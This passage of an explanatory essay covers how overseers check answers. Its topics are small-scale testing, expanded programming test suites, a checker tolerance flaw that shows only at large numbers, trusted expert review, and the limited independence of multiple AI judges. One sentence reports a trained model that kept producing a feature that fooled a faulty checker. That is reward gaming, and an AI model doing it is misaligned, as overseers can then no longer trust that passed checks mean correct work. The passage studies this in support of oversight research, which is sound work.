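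Testing an answer at small scale lets a judge rely on results instead of argument. The offline learning systems described earlier improved greatly when Mao and colleagues let them practise in the simulated mazes. Programs are also easy to test, but a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded a standard set of programming tests 80-fold. Larger test sets can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones turned out to be wrong.

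Some errors also appear only at large scale. One checker in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it correctly rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the true answer was 10,000 or more. Testing it only on small numbers would not have revealed the problem. A small trial can also miss a benefit, since the new algorithms for 3-SAT save nothing at any size that a computer could handle.

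If no quick test is good enough, the overseer can hold the answer for review by someone more reliable. This avoids rejecting it permanently or accepting it too soon, but expert time is limited. In training experiments that indicate how much trusted review might be needed, Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required a perfect check every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker.

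Choosing the right cases for review can reduce the harm to rare but superior answers. In another experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model learning from its own majority answers also received true labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two. An answer that all nine flag as strange may therefore deserve a human expert's attention before anyone discards it.
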